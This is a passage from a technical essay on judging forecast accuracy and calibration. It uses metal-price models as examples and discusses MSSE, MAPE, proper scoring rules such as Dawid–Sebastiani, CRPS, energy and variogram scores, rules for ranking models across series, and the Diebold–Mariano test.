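The control-chart paper also suggests that forecasters did not have to choose between the two measures for these metals. Its model of price changes has the same form as discount weighted regression in the metals study, and both forecast the next price as the last price plus a drifting average change. Over the first 150 days, Triantafyllopoulos obtained MSSE values of 0.993, 1.486, 0.866 and 1.323. The values for aluminium and lead are inside the normal band for 150 forecasts, 0.77 to 1.23. The four values sum to 4.67, much closer to 4 than the autoregression's 6.09, and the percentage errors were only about 1.0% to 1.5%.

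The two results cover different numbers of days, so the comparison is not exact. But the extra days can hardly explain discount weighted regression's sum of 7.27 in the metals study. If the two versions had been identical, the sum would have had to average about 13.8 over the last 60 days.

Different settings are a more likely explanation. In the control-chart paper, Triantafyllopoulos recommends trying several discount factors on the early data and keeping the one that forecasts best. Neither paper gives the discount factor for the drift model of the metals, so the poor MSSE of discount weighted regression may reflect the chosen setting more than a weakness of the method.

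### Why the autoregression's errors were so large

A vector autoregression can reproduce the no-change forecast, so the form of the model did not prevent accurate forecasts. The problem must be in the coefficients that the filter estimated.

The low discount factor is an obvious suspect. *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model* (2022) explains that, with a discount factor $\delta$, data from $i$ periods ago have weight $\delta^i$. At 0.35, the weights fall from 1 to 0.35, 0.12 and 0.04 within three days. Over an unlimited past they add up to

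$$1+0.35+0.35^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.35}\approx1.5.$$

The model thus had the equivalent of about one and a half days of data from which to estimate eight coefficients for each metal.

The forecasts also become very wide. Each day's copper price gives only one equation for copper's eight coefficients, so it provides little information about most combinations of them, but discounting multiplies the variance of every combination by $1/0.35\approx2.9$ each day. If the prices provided no information about a combination for ten days, its variance would grow about 36,000-fold. Control engineers call this problem estimator windup. It may also be why the calculations failed at lower discount factors.

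Triantafyllopoulos's graph of the estimated noise variances supports this explanation of the wide forecasts. All four variances stay below about 14, which means a noise standard deviation of less than \$4 a tonne. The rough calculation above gave a total stated standard deviation of about \$127 for lead, so almost all of it must have come from uncertainty about the coefficients.

Other work has found similar problems with too much drift. *Sparse Bayesian State-Space and Time-Varying Parameter Models* (2022) compared drift variances of 0.001 and 0.000001 in a simulation with two constant coefficients. The larger value made the uncertainty intervals much wider, and it was no longer clear whether the coefficients were constant.

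Forecasters of exchange rates have also been cautious about drifting coefficients. *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series models* (2022) tested an earlier finding by Abbate and Marcellino that drifting coefficients do not improve vector autoregressions' forecasts. It compared constant coefficients with a set of discount factors, none below 0.5. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) keeps the coefficients constant in all the autoregressions it combines for exchange rates.

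However, the discount factor cannot fully explain the results for the metals. The time-varying models usually had smaller percentage errors than the fixed ones. The fixed model with one lag does no discounting and has only four coefficients per metal, yet its MAPE for lead was 14.3%, about ten times the no-change estimate.

Poor early forecasts could have raised the averages of all these models. Triantafyllopoulos does not mention excluding a start-up period from the metals study. Both the control-chart paper and the volatility study define the measures as averages over every forecast from the first day, so the averages probably include all the early errors.

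The paper does not report the starting values for the metals. For cases with little prior knowledge, Triantafyllopoulos suggests a starting variance of 1,000 for each hidden quantity, and the simulations used this variance with a starting mean of zero. If all the coefficients of an autoregression start at zero, its first price forecast is zero. This 100% error adds about 0.5 percentage points to a MAPE over 210 days.

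The same start would affect the matrix-variate model more. Its first forecast would also be zero. Because the level and slope are equally uncertain at the start, the filter would then attribute part of the first price to the slope. The estimated slope would be about half the price, so the second forecast would be about 50% too high. Together, the two errors would add 0.7 points to the MAPE.

Without them, the model's MAPEs would be about 1.2%, 1.5%, 1.9% and 1.8%, almost the same as discount weighted regression's 1.3%, 1.5%, 1.7% and 1.7%. The start alone could explain nearly all of the gap between these two models. Discount weighted regression does not have to estimate the price level, because its equation already includes the last price.

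Early errors would have to be much worse to explain the autoregression's average. If its forecasts for lead missed by 1.5% on ordinary days, an average of 11.6% over 210 days would also require the equivalent of 21 forecasts that missed by 100%. A first forecast of zero would account for only one of those. The time-varying models' MAPE for lead rose steadily from 8.4% with one lag to 39.1% with ten, which is consistent with early errors because more coefficients take longer to estimate. But models with too many coefficients can also forecast badly throughout a record, so the rise does not show when the errors occurred.

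The starting estimate of the noise covariance may have made the errors larger. Triantafyllopoulos warns that a bad starting value can lead to poor estimates, especially with financial series. If the starting variances were far too small, a fixed autoregression would treat the first prices as almost exact and give them too much weight for the rest of the record. This could explain why even the fixed model with one lag had large errors.

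Triantafyllopoulos published only the averages, but a plot of the daily percentage errors would help distinguish these explanations. Start-up errors should fade after the first weeks, while the effects of a short memory should continue.

A different starting point would also have been easy to try. Litterman's prior for vector autoregressions, from work that the metals study cites, centres each series on a random walk. In the two-lag model, this means starting with the identity as the coefficient matrix for the first lag and zeros for the second. The first forecasts would then be of no change, and a small starting variance would keep later ones close to that until the data supported something else.

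## Scores that judge the error and the stated uncertainty together

The MSSE and the MAPE favoured different models of the metals, and neither measure shows how much accuracy is worth giving up for better calibration. A proper score measures accuracy and calibration together. It gives each forecast distribution a penalty once the outcome is known, and the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the true distribution. The score is strictly proper if every other distribution has a higher expected penalty.

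### The logarithmic and Dawid–Sebastiani scores

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the density that the model gave to the actual outcome, so a model does well if it considered the outcome likely. For a normal forecast of $p$ series, it equals

$$\tfrac12\left(p\log 2\pi+\log\det Q_t+e_t'Q_t^{-1}e_t\right).$$

Doubling this and dropping the constant gives the Dawid–Sebastiani score,

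$$\text{DSS}_t=\log\det Q_t+e_t'Q_t^{-1}e_t.$$

The second term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, whose average over time is the sum of the MSSE entries. Very large forecast variances would push that sum towards zero. The first term counters this by penalizing wide forecast regions, since the volume of a normal forecast region is proportional to the square root of $\det Q_t$.

In the first two-series example, the stated variances were 4 and 1 with a covariance of 1, so the determinant was 3 and its logarithm was 1.10. Adding the squared distance of 6.33 gives a score of 7.43. If the model were correct, the expected score would be $1.10+2=3.10$.

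For one series, suppose the model states a variance $q$, and the errors have variance $v$ and average $b$. The expected score is

$$\log q+\frac{m}{q},\qquad m=v+b^2.$$

The score $\log q+m/q$ has derivative $1/q-m/q^2$ in the stated variance $q$. The derivative is negative below $q=m$ and positive above it, so the score is lowest when the stated variance equals the mean squared error $m$. The score is then $\log m+1$, which is lowest when the bias is zero and $m$ equals the true variance $v$. The true mean and variance therefore minimize the score together.

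Writing $r=m/q$ for the expected MSSE turns the same expression into

$$\log m+(r-\log r).$$

The first term depends only on the size of the errors, and the bracket depends only on the MSSE and is smallest at $r=1$. The score penalizes overconfidence more than the same degree of caution. Stating half the right standard deviation makes $r=4$ and raises the bracket 1.61 above its minimum, while stating double makes $r=0.25$ and raises it by 0.64.

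This split requires a constant stated variance, but the score does not. In the earlier example, the error variance was 1 in calm periods and 9 in turbulent ones. A model with a constant stated variance of 5 scores 2.61, while one whose stated variance matches the error variance in each period scores 2.10, although both have an expected MSSE of one.

Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that the Dawid–Sebastiani score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the forecast's mean and variance. It always gives the same score to a normal forecast and a Student t forecast with the same mean and covariance. The logarithmic score is strictly proper and can give them different scores.

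### Scoring models A and B

Model A had small errors and was overconfident, while model B had large errors and was perfectly calibrated. The table gives scores for both, along with two versions of A with the same point forecasts but different standard deviations.

| Model | Actual standard deviation of errors | Stated standard deviation | Log of stated variance | MSSE | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
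| A | 1 | 0.7 | −0.71 | 2.04 | 1.33 |
| A, corrected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, very overconfident | 1 | 0.3 | −2.41 | 11.11 | 8.70 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 1.00 | 4.22 |

A's score is better than B's by 2.89. Half of that gap is the average difference in log density, so A typically assigned the outcome about four times the density that B did. A's overconfidence worsens its score by only 0.33.

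A scores better as long as its stated standard deviation is between 0.41 (an MSSE of about 6) and 8.2.

If A's stated uncertainty is 0.3, it scores much worse than B. Its nominal 95% interval then contains the outcome only 44% of the time, so anyone who has to use the intervals as stated may well be better off with B. But the score measures the forecasts as stated, not how easily someone could correct them.

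### Rescaling the covariance

A single constant can repair steady overconfidence. Replace every $Q_t$ by $cQ_t$, and write $D$ for the average squared Mahalanobis distance. The average score becomes

$$p\log c+\frac{D}{c}+\text{the average of }\log\det Q_t,$$

which is lowest at $c=D/p$, the average of the MSSE entries. The point forecasts and the stated correlations stay the same.

The constant should come from earlier data, and a short record is often enough. With 100 normal errors from one series, the estimate of $c$ has a standard deviation of about 14%, which raises the expected score by only about 0.01. Model A would still get nearly all of the available improvement of 0.33.

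Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, apply this method to forecasts of temperature, wind speed, humidity and two kinds of air pressure at 96 Korean weather stations. They fit one rescaling constant for each forecast horizon on separate data. With five variables, the average squared distance should be 5. Rescaling reduced the average deviation from this target at five of the six horizons, including a drop from 1.32 to 0.61 at 12 hours ahead.

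One constant cannot fix every fault. In the metals study, the matrix-variate model's MSSE was 2.44 for copper and 0.98 for lead. Its constant would be 1.65, which would bring copper closer to one, at 1.47, but move lead further from it, to 0.60. A separate constant for each series, which Yi and Seo also consider, would help if the individual variances are wrong. Neither method corrects wrong correlations or helps the model that always states a variance of 5, because its MSSE is already one.

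### A rough score for aluminium

The published metals tables do not include a logarithmic or Dawid–Sebastiani score, but either can be roughly estimated from the error size and the MSSE. The estimate assumes normal errors, a constant stated variance and no correlation between the metals. If the errors are normal, the root mean squared error, as a percentage of the price, is about 1.25 times the MAPE.

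| Model | MAPE for aluminium | Implied root mean squared error | MSSE | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying autoregression | 6.5% | 8.1% | 1.296 | 5.2 |
| Discount weighted regression | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.202 | 2.4 |

Discount weighted regression wins by 2.8 despite its worse MSSE. The same calculation favours it on the other three metals, by 2.7 to 3.7.

These estimates are fragile, mainly because they assume constant variance. Suppose the autoregression's stated standard deviation were 1% of the price on 90% of days and 63% of the price on the other 10%, with the same MSSE on both sets of days. Its MAPE would still be 6.5%, but its score would be 2.1, slightly better than the 2.4 estimated for discount weighted regression. Something like this could have happened if most of the autoregression's large errors came in the first weeks, when its stated uncertainty was also large.

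Correlation also matters, partly because the entry of 1.296 mixes the metals' errors. In a joint score for two metals, a stated correlation of 0.99 also lowers $\log\det Q_t$ by 3.9 compared with a correlation of zero, which is more than the whole gap for aluminium. A firm ranking would require the daily $e_t$ and $Q_t$. The Kalman filter produces both at every step, so computing the score would have taken little extra work.

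### Likelihood and MSSE in the metals volatility study

Triantafyllopoulos reported a likelihood in the volatility study of the same metals, and the settings that scored best on it differed from those that scored best on the MSSE. The model has one discount factor for the volatility of aluminium and zinc and another for copper and lead. The table shows three of the combinations Triantafyllopoulos tried, with the MSSE values listed in the order aluminium, copper, lead, zinc. A higher log-likelihood is better.

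| Factor for aluminium and zinc | Factor for copper and lead | MSSE | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.11, 2.82, 2.71, 0.98 | −23,980 |
| 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.05, 1.37, 1.34, 0.94 | −32,971 |
| 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.05, 1.00, 1.00, 0.95 | −45,997 |

The first row is best by likelihood, and the last is best by MSSE. Triantafyllopoulos chose the middle row as a compromise, describing its MSSE as reasonable and its likelihood as not very low.

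Triantafyllopoulos also treated the compromise's low value-at-risk as an advantage. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on 5% of days. A model can lower this figure by understating the risk, so a low value is evidence of quality only if actual losses exceed it about as often as they should.

A logarithmic score is normally a good way to settle such a conflict, but this likelihood does not measure forecast quality alone. For each day $t$, it multiplies the density of the observed returns given the hidden noise covariance $\Sigma_t$ by the density of $\Sigma_t$ given the previous day's $\Sigma_{t-1}$. The second density measures how plausible the estimated path of volatility is under the model, not how well the model forecast the returns.

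The size of the differences suggests that this second part dominates. Between the last two rows, the log-likelihood falls by 13,026, or about 39 per day. The two settings produce the same point forecasts, and their MSSE values imply that the stated variances differ by only about a third for copper and lead and hardly at all for the other two. A difference of that size would normally change the log density of a day's returns by less than one.

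The first part has a problem too, because Triantafyllopoulos replaces the unknown $\Sigma_t$ with an estimate that already includes day $t$'s returns, which makes large standardized errors smaller. If the newest squared error has a weight of 22% in a variance estimate, an error of five forecast standard deviations raises that estimate from 1 to 6.3, and the squared standardized error falls from 25 to 4.

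With constant volatility, the log-likelihood is −10,345, the best value, even though the MSSE is only 0.16 for aluminium and 0.08 for zinc. This log-likelihood is not comparable with the others because its formula omits the density of the volatility path. Triantafyllopoulos warns against using that formula without strong evidence that volatility is constant.

A pure forecast score would use only the density that the model gave each day's returns before seeing them, which here is a Student t. In the share-price study, Triantafyllopoulos gives the ratio of two models' forecast densities for the next observation, and summing the logarithm of this ratio over time gives the difference between the models' total logarithmic scores. However, the likelihood in that study also includes the density of the volatility path. *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model* instead ranks 80 combinations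 of discount factors and other settings by their log predictive likelihood, which scores each observation using only earlier data.

The choice of density matters here because, with the compromise's 3.5 or so degrees of freedom, the infinite variance of the squared standardized errors makes the average Dawid–Sebastiani score as unstable as the MSSE. For one series with $k$ degrees of freedom, the part of the Student t logarithmic score that depends on the standardized error is

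$$\frac{k+1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{u_t^2}{k-2}\right).$$

With $k=3.5$, an error of ten standard deviations adds about 9.5 to the Student t score but would add 50 to a normal logarithmic score. The Student t score has finite variance under the model, so its average is much more stable. When models differ in $k$, the comparison must also include the constants in their densities, because these depend on $k$.

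### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures distances instead of densities. For one series, let $X$ and $X'$ be independent draws from the forecast distribution. Then

$$\text{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|.$$

The first term is the average distance from the forecast distribution to the outcome. The second rewards spread, so a forecaster does best by stating the uncertainty honestly. The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and it has the same units as the data. For a forecast of a single value it equals the absolute error, so a full forecast distribution can be compared directly with the no-change forecast.

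Model A has an expected CRPS of 0.58, and B has 2.82. If A's stated standard deviation were 0.3, its CRPS would rise only to 0.66, still far below B's, although its Dawid–Sebastiani score would be worse than B's. With a stated standard deviation of zero, A's CRPS would equal its mean absolute error, 0.80. The CRPS therefore penalizes overconfidence much less than the Dawid–Sebastiani score does. That may suit someone who mainly wants small errors, but it is a drawback for someone who sets safety margins from the stated uncertainty.

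The CRPS also gives more weight to volatile periods. A correct normal forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.56 times its standard deviation, so days with a standard deviation of 4 contribute four times as much as days with a standard deviation of 1. The Dawid–Sebastiani score penalizes the same proportional mistake equally on both kinds of day.

### The energy and variogram scores

The energy score extends the CRPS to several series by replacing absolute values with the ordinary length of a vector:

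$$\text{ES}=E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12E\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

It is also strictly proper when the lengths have finite expectations. It needs only random draws from the forecast, which makes it useful for weather ensembles and other models that provide no density. The Dawid–Sebastiani score can be awkward for such models because the analyst has to estimate a covariance matrix from the draws and invert it. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) warns of numerical problems when the sample is small. A dynamic linear model avoids this estimation because it gives $Q_t$ directly.

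The energy score usually has no simple formula, so analysts estimate it from draws. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) gives two estimators that differ in how they compute the score's second term. One compares every pair of draws, and the other uses each draw only once. With 1,000 draws, the first needs about 500,000 comparisons for that term and the second needs 500.

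The energy score also depends on the units of each series. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that multiplying all the series by a constant only rescales the score. Multiplying just one series changes its weight, and series with larger errors dominate the distances. If the metals were scored in dollars, copper would count most, because its average errors were more than twice those of the others. Percentage returns would give a better balance. Changing units does not affect how models compare on the Dawid–Sebastiani score, because it adds the same constant to every model's score.

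The variogram score looks at differences between series:

$$\text{VS}_a=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\left(|y_i-y_j|^a-E|X_i-X_j|^a\right)^2.$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are not negative, and the power $a$ is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. If two series move together, their difference varies little, so a forecast with the wrong correlation implies differences of the wrong size.

The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. If every forecast is too high by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same, and so does the score. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) therefore advises against using it alone. The score also cannot distinguish a wrong correlation from wrong variances, since either can change the expected size of a difference.

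### Which faults the scores detect

Forecasters disagree about whether the energy score can detect wrong correlations. In *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) summarize an influential simulation by Pinson and Tastu with two normal variables. The energy score detected errors in the mean but responded weakly to wrong variances and even more weakly to wrong correlations. The score rose by only 7% even when a forecast treated perfectly correlated variables as uncorrelated.

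But a small percentage rise can be easy to detect if it is steady from day to day. A better guide is the mean daily difference between the faulty and correct forecasts' scores, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The table gives this ratio for three faults in normal forecasts whose true standard deviations are all 1. For one series, the energy score is the CRPS, and the variogram score does not apply.

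| Fault | Rise in energy score | Ratio, Dawid–Sebastiani | Ratio, energy | Ratio, variogram ($a=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One series, forecast 0.5 too high | 12% | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| One series, stated standard deviation 0.7 | 2.6% | 0.22 | 0.20 | – |
| Two series, stated correlation 0 instead of 0.8 | 2.9% | 0.64 | about 0.7 | 0.58 |

The percentages match Pinson and Tastu's pattern, with a large rise for the wrong mean and small rises for the other two faults, but the ratios do not. By the ratios, the wrong correlation is the easiest of the three faults to detect, and the energy score detects it about as well as the other two scores do. The variogram score more than doubles when the correlation is wrong, but it also varies more from day to day relative to its average. With 100 independent forecasts, the ratios are ten times as large, so the average rise for the wrong correlation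 is about six or seven standard errors on any of the three scores.

*Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It divided the average score difference by its standard error and found the energy score almost as powerful as the Dawid–Sebastiani score. When the true correlation was zero, the energy score gave a statistic of about 4 or more for stated correlations of 0.4 and above, while the variogram score reached that level only at 0.6. The variogram score did better when the correlations were larger.

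Alexander and colleagues found the opposite order in a more realistic setting. They fitted eight models to daily commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates from 1991 to 2018, with eight series in each data set. They generated outcomes from each model in turn and tested how well the scores distinguished it from the other seven. Overall, the variogram score with power 0.5 did better than the energy score and the variogram scores with powers 1 and 2. The models differed in the distributions of individual series as well as in the correlations between them, so this result does not show how well the scores detect wrong correlations alone. The best score seems to depend on how the models differ.

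Real weather forecasts show how far apart the sizes of the effects can be. Yi and Seo replaced their model's correlations with zeros and kept each variable's mean and variance. The logarithmic score rose by 2.3 to 4.6 per station, but the energy score rose by less than 1%. Two of their variables, pressure at the station and pressure adjusted to sea level, are almost perfectly correlated. For two normal variables with correlation $\rho$, wrongly stating a correlation of zero raises the expected logarithmic score by

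$$-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2),$$

which has no upper limit as $\rho$ approaches one. The rise in the energy score stays small. Yi and Seo conclude that the energy score is less sensitive to correlation, but percentages alone do not show which score would detect the fault more reliably.

Two proper scores also gave conflicting results in their experiments. Their model sets a minimum on part of the covariance matrix to keep the calculations stable. Lowering this minimum in an earlier version improved the logarithmic score at all six forecast horizons but worsened the energy score at five. Like the measures that are consistent for the mean, proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently.

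Using different kinds of scores helps expose such conflicts. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared various scores for the same models across many data sets. Density-based scores correlated more strongly with each other than with energy-type scores. Agreement between a logarithmic score and an energy score is therefore better evidence than agreement between two density-based scores.

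Disagreement between two scores can also help locate a fault in a model. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) fits models of how drivers follow the car ahead. Errors in speed accumulate into errors in the gap between cars, so the gap errors are strongly correlated over time. The paper estimates the model's settings once by minimizing the energy score and once by minimizing the variogram score. If the two sets of estimates differ, the model's correlation structure is probably inadequate.

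Forecasts can also be scored on the quantity that the user needs. Pic and colleagues show how to build proper scores by transforming the forecasts and outcomes, for example into a total or a difference, and then applying a score for one variable. Yi and Seo did this for the difference between the two pressures. Removing the correlations made the stated standard deviation of that difference 9 times as large one hour ahead and 32 times as large 48 hours ahead. The smaller change of using the same correlations at every station and time worsened the CRPS of the difference by 11% to 25%.

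However, setting the model's correlations to zero gave slightly better probabilities for a rare combination of hot and dry weather at horizons of 6 to 48 hours. A good joint score therefore does not guarantee good forecasts of the difference between two prices, so a metals trader who holds copper against zinc should score forecasts of that difference directly.

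## Ranking models over several series and testing the difference

A joint score gives each model one number for all the series together. The MSSE and the MAPE give one figure per series, so one model can do better than another on copper but worse on zinc. Discount weighted regression had the lowest MAPE on all four metals, so it ranks first however one combines the MAPEs. When no model is best on every series, the analyst needs a rule for combining the figures, and the choice of rule can determine which model ranks first.

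### Combining percentage errors

Suppose a company forecasts the sales of three products with two models, E and F. The table gives the MAPE of each model and of the no-change forecast.

| Product | Share of sales | No-change | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 2% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Second | 8% | 5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Third | 2% | 20% | 24% | 18% |

Neither model is better on every product, and four common rules split evenly between them.

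| Rule | Model E | Model F | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 10.1% | 8.3% | F |
| Average weighted by sales | 2.46% | 2.56% | E |
| Average rank | 1.33 | 1.67 | E |
| Geometric mean of ratios to no change | 0.99 | 0.97 | F |

The third product dominates the simple average because its percentage errors are the largest, although it brings in only 2% of sales. Weighting by sales nearly removes its influence. The average rank reflects how often a model beats the others, but not by how much.

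The geometric mean multiplies the ratios and takes the root, so E's is the cube root of $0.9\times0.9\times1.2$. A given proportional gain has the same effect on it in any series. If E had halved the no-change errors on the first two products, its geometric mean would be 0.67, better than F's, but its simple average, 9.2%, would still be worse than F's.

The geometric mean is the right average for ratios because the arithmetic mean can give contradictory results. If one model has half the other's error on one series and double on another, the arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.25 whichever model is the benchmark, so each looks 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) point out in *fev-bench* that ranking models by the geometric mean also gives the same order whichever benchmark is used. The drawback is that cutting an error from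 0.02% to 0.01% counts as much as cutting one from 20% to 10%.

Adding models to a comparison can also reverse the order of two models' average ranks, even when their forecasts stay the same. Suppose we add two models that are both worse than E and F on the first two products but between them on the third. F's ranks stay at 2, 2 and 1, while E's become 1, 1 and 4. F now has the better average rank, 1.67 against 2.00.

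A company that knows what its forecast errors cost should weight each series by value. Someone comparing methods for general use has no such weights, so the geometric mean is the safest of the four.

### Measuring how far an MSSE is from one

None of these rules works on raw MSSE values, because the ideal value is one, not the lowest possible. Ranking models by their distance from one favours forecasts that are too wide, because of the asymmetry described earlier. Values of 0.5 and 2 are equally wrong as variance ratios, but 0.5 is only half as far from one as 2 is.

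In the share-price study, one run had MSSE values of 2.408 and 2.046, and another had 0.044 and 0.026. Their average distances from one are 1.23 and 0.97 respectively, so the second run would rank higher on this measure, although its stated variances were more than twenty times too large.

The absolute logarithm, $|\log \text{MSSE}|$, removes the asymmetry, giving 0.69 for an MSSE of either 0.5 or 2. It averages 0.80 and 3.39 for the two share-price runs, which correspond to typical errors in the variance by factors of about 2.2 and 30. The absolute value has to be taken before averaging over series, because otherwise the logarithms of 0.5 and 2 would average to zero, the same as a perfect score.

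For the three metals models, the averages are 0.41 for the time-varying autoregression, 0.45 for the matrix-variate model and 0.59 for discount weighted regression. Plain distance gives the same order, because eleven of the twelve values are above one. With normal errors and 210 forecasts, a correct model would average about 0.08 by chance, so the gap of 0.04 between the first two models is too small to rank them.

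Equal treatment of both directions is itself a choice. Someone who sets safety margins may prefer the Dawid–Sebastiani score's heavier penalty for overconfidence.

### Rankings that change when the series are recombined

The same forecasts can often be expressed in several forms. For example, forecasts of two prices are also forecasts of one price and the gap between them. Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, showed that rankings by mean squared error can change between such forms. One method can have the lowest error for levels, another for differences, and yet another for combinations of the variables.

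Models G and H both give unbiased forecasts of two prices. Model G's errors have a variance of 1 for each price and a correlation of 0.8. Model H's errors have a variance of 0.9 for each price and are uncorrelated. The table shows the sum of the mean squared errors for three ways of presenting the same forecasts.

| Quantities scored | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Both prices | 2.0 | 1.8 |
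| First price and the difference | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| First price and the total | 4.6 | 2.7 |

H wins on the prices themselves, but G wins once the difference replaces the second price, because G's errors mostly cancel in it.

Clements and Hendry's remedy is a criterion based on a determinant. For one-step forecasts, let $S$ be the average of $e_te_t'$. If a matrix $M$ turns the original series into new combinations, the errors become $Me_t$, and

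$$\det(MSM')=(\det M)^2\det S.$$

The factor $(\det M)^2$ is the same for every model, so it cannot change the ranking. In the example, the determinant is 0.36 for G and 0.81 for H in all three rows. Changing the units of a series does not change the ranking either, for the same reason.

Ranking models by the determinant is like ranking them by the Dawid–Sebastiani score after giving each model the constant covariance that gives it the best average score. That covariance is the model's own $S$, and the resulting average score is $\log\det S+p$. The determinant does not depend on the model's own $Q_t$, so it cannot be used to detect a badly calibrated model.

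For forecasts several steps ahead, the determinant of the second-moment matrix of the errors at a single horizon is not enough, because switching between levels and differences mixes errors from different horizons. Clements and Hendry therefore stack the errors from all horizons into one vector and take the determinant of its second-moment matrix.

Twelve econometricians, including Engle and Granger, replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Forecasting* (Baillie, Diebold and colleagues, 1993). Hendry and Martinez (2016) recount two of the objections in *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations*. One, from Engle, was that the criterion gives too much weight to one-step errors. With known parameters and a constant error variance, these errors determine the ranking at every horizon. Hendry and Martinez answer that this no longer holds when the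 parameters are estimated, and that the sum of mean squared errors has the same property.

Granger objected on practical grounds that the estimated determinant is zero when the number of series times the number of horizons exceeds the number of forecasts. One study that Hendry and Martinez list had 5 variables, 16 horizons and 28 forecasts, which made it necessary to assume that errors in different variables were uncorrelated. That assumption discards much of what the determinant is meant to capture. Hendry and Martinez propose a more stable estimate, which usually ranked the forecasts correctly in their simulations. The 210 forecasts for the four metals are more than enough to avoid this problem at a single one-step horizon.

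Armstrong and Fildes (1995), in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, objected that a ranking's stability under recombination is only one of several things that matter. They also doubted that Clements and Hendry's simulation resembled real data, and argued that squared errors are a poor basis for comparing methods.

The first of these objections seems the strongest. A trader who holds one unit of each metal cares about the total, whose error variance is 3.6 under G and 1.8 under H. Ranking by the determinant would still favor G, because G's advantage on the difference is proportionally larger. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, concedes that the case for such a criterion is "not compelling" and that forecasters often report several measures.

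### Levels and changes one step ahead

For one-step forecasts, switching from levels to changes leaves squared errors alone. Yesterday's value is known, so it cancels:

$$(y_t-y_{t-1})-(f_t-y_{t-1})=y_t-f_t.$$

The stated covariance and the MSSE are also the same, but the percentage errors differ. If a price rises from 100 to 102 and the forecast was 101, the error is 1.0% of the price but 50% of the change.

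Dividing each error by the actual price change can reverse a ranking. Suppose a price starts at 100 on two occasions and moves to 100.1 on one and 105 on the other. The first model misses by 0.2 and 1.0, and the second misses by 0.5 both times. The second model has the smaller mean absolute error, 0.5 against 0.6, but the first has the smaller mean error as a percentage of the price change, 110% against 255%.

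| Errors as a percentage of | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| The price | 0.58% | 0.49% |
| The change in price | 110% | 255% |

The occasion when the price changed by only 0.1 dominates the second row, because dividing by such a small change turns a small error into hundreds of per cent. A MAPE on changes also gives the no-change forecast exactly 100% whenever the price moves, however small its errors are. Of the two denominators, only the level is sensible for prices.

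### The Diebold–Mariano test

Even with an agreed ranking rule, a model may have the lower average error by luck. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives the example of two sets of inflation forecasts with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. One set had to have the lower error in any given sample, even if both were equally accurate in the long run. The test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995 checks whether the observed gap is larger than chance would explain. It has four steps when applied to the absolute percentage errors of two models on one series.

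1. For each period, subtract the second model's percentage error from the first's: $d_t=|e_{1t}|/y_t-|e_{2t}|/y_t$, where $e_{1t}$ and $e_{2t}$ are the two models' errors.
2. Average these differences over the $N$ periods to get $\bar d$, which is the difference between the two MAPEs.
3. Estimate the standard error of $\bar d$. If $\hat\gamma_j$ is the estimated covariance between differences $j$ periods apart, it is
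$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat\gamma_0+2(\hat\gamma_1+\dots+\hat\gamma_J)}{N}}.$$
4. Divide $\bar d$ by its standard error and compare the result with a standard normal distribution. Values beyond ±1.96 reject equal accuracy at the 5% level.

Suppose that over 210 days two models' MAPEs differ by 0.2 percentage points and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the differences are uncorrelated over time, the standard error is 0.104 and the statistic is 1.93, just short of significance at the 5% level. If differences on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.2 and those further apart are uncorrelated, the statistic falls to 1.63.

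The number of covariances to include, $J$, is a matter of judgement. Ideal one-step forecasts have uncorrelated errors, which suggests $J = 0$, but real forecasts are rarely ideal, and volatile periods can make the differences cluster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes an alternative that sets $J$ to $N^{1/4}$ rounded down, or 3 for 210 forecasts. This choice tends to give larger standard errors.

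The test assumes that the differences have a constant mean, a finite constant variance, and covariances that depend only on the time between them. Diebold recommends plotting the differences to check this. In the metals study, such a plot might have shown a huge gap between the autoregression and discount weighted regression in the first weeks and a smaller one later, in which case a single average would describe neither period well.

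Percentage errors can break the test's assumption of finite variance. Franses simulated a series centred on zero and forecast it with two equally accurate models, 1,000 times in each of 10,000 runs. With squared, absolute or scaled errors, the test statistic followed the normal distribution. With ordinary or symmetric percentage errors, its distribution was far from normal, so the usual cutoffs were wrong. Metal prices stay far from zero, so the test should be valid for their percentage errors.

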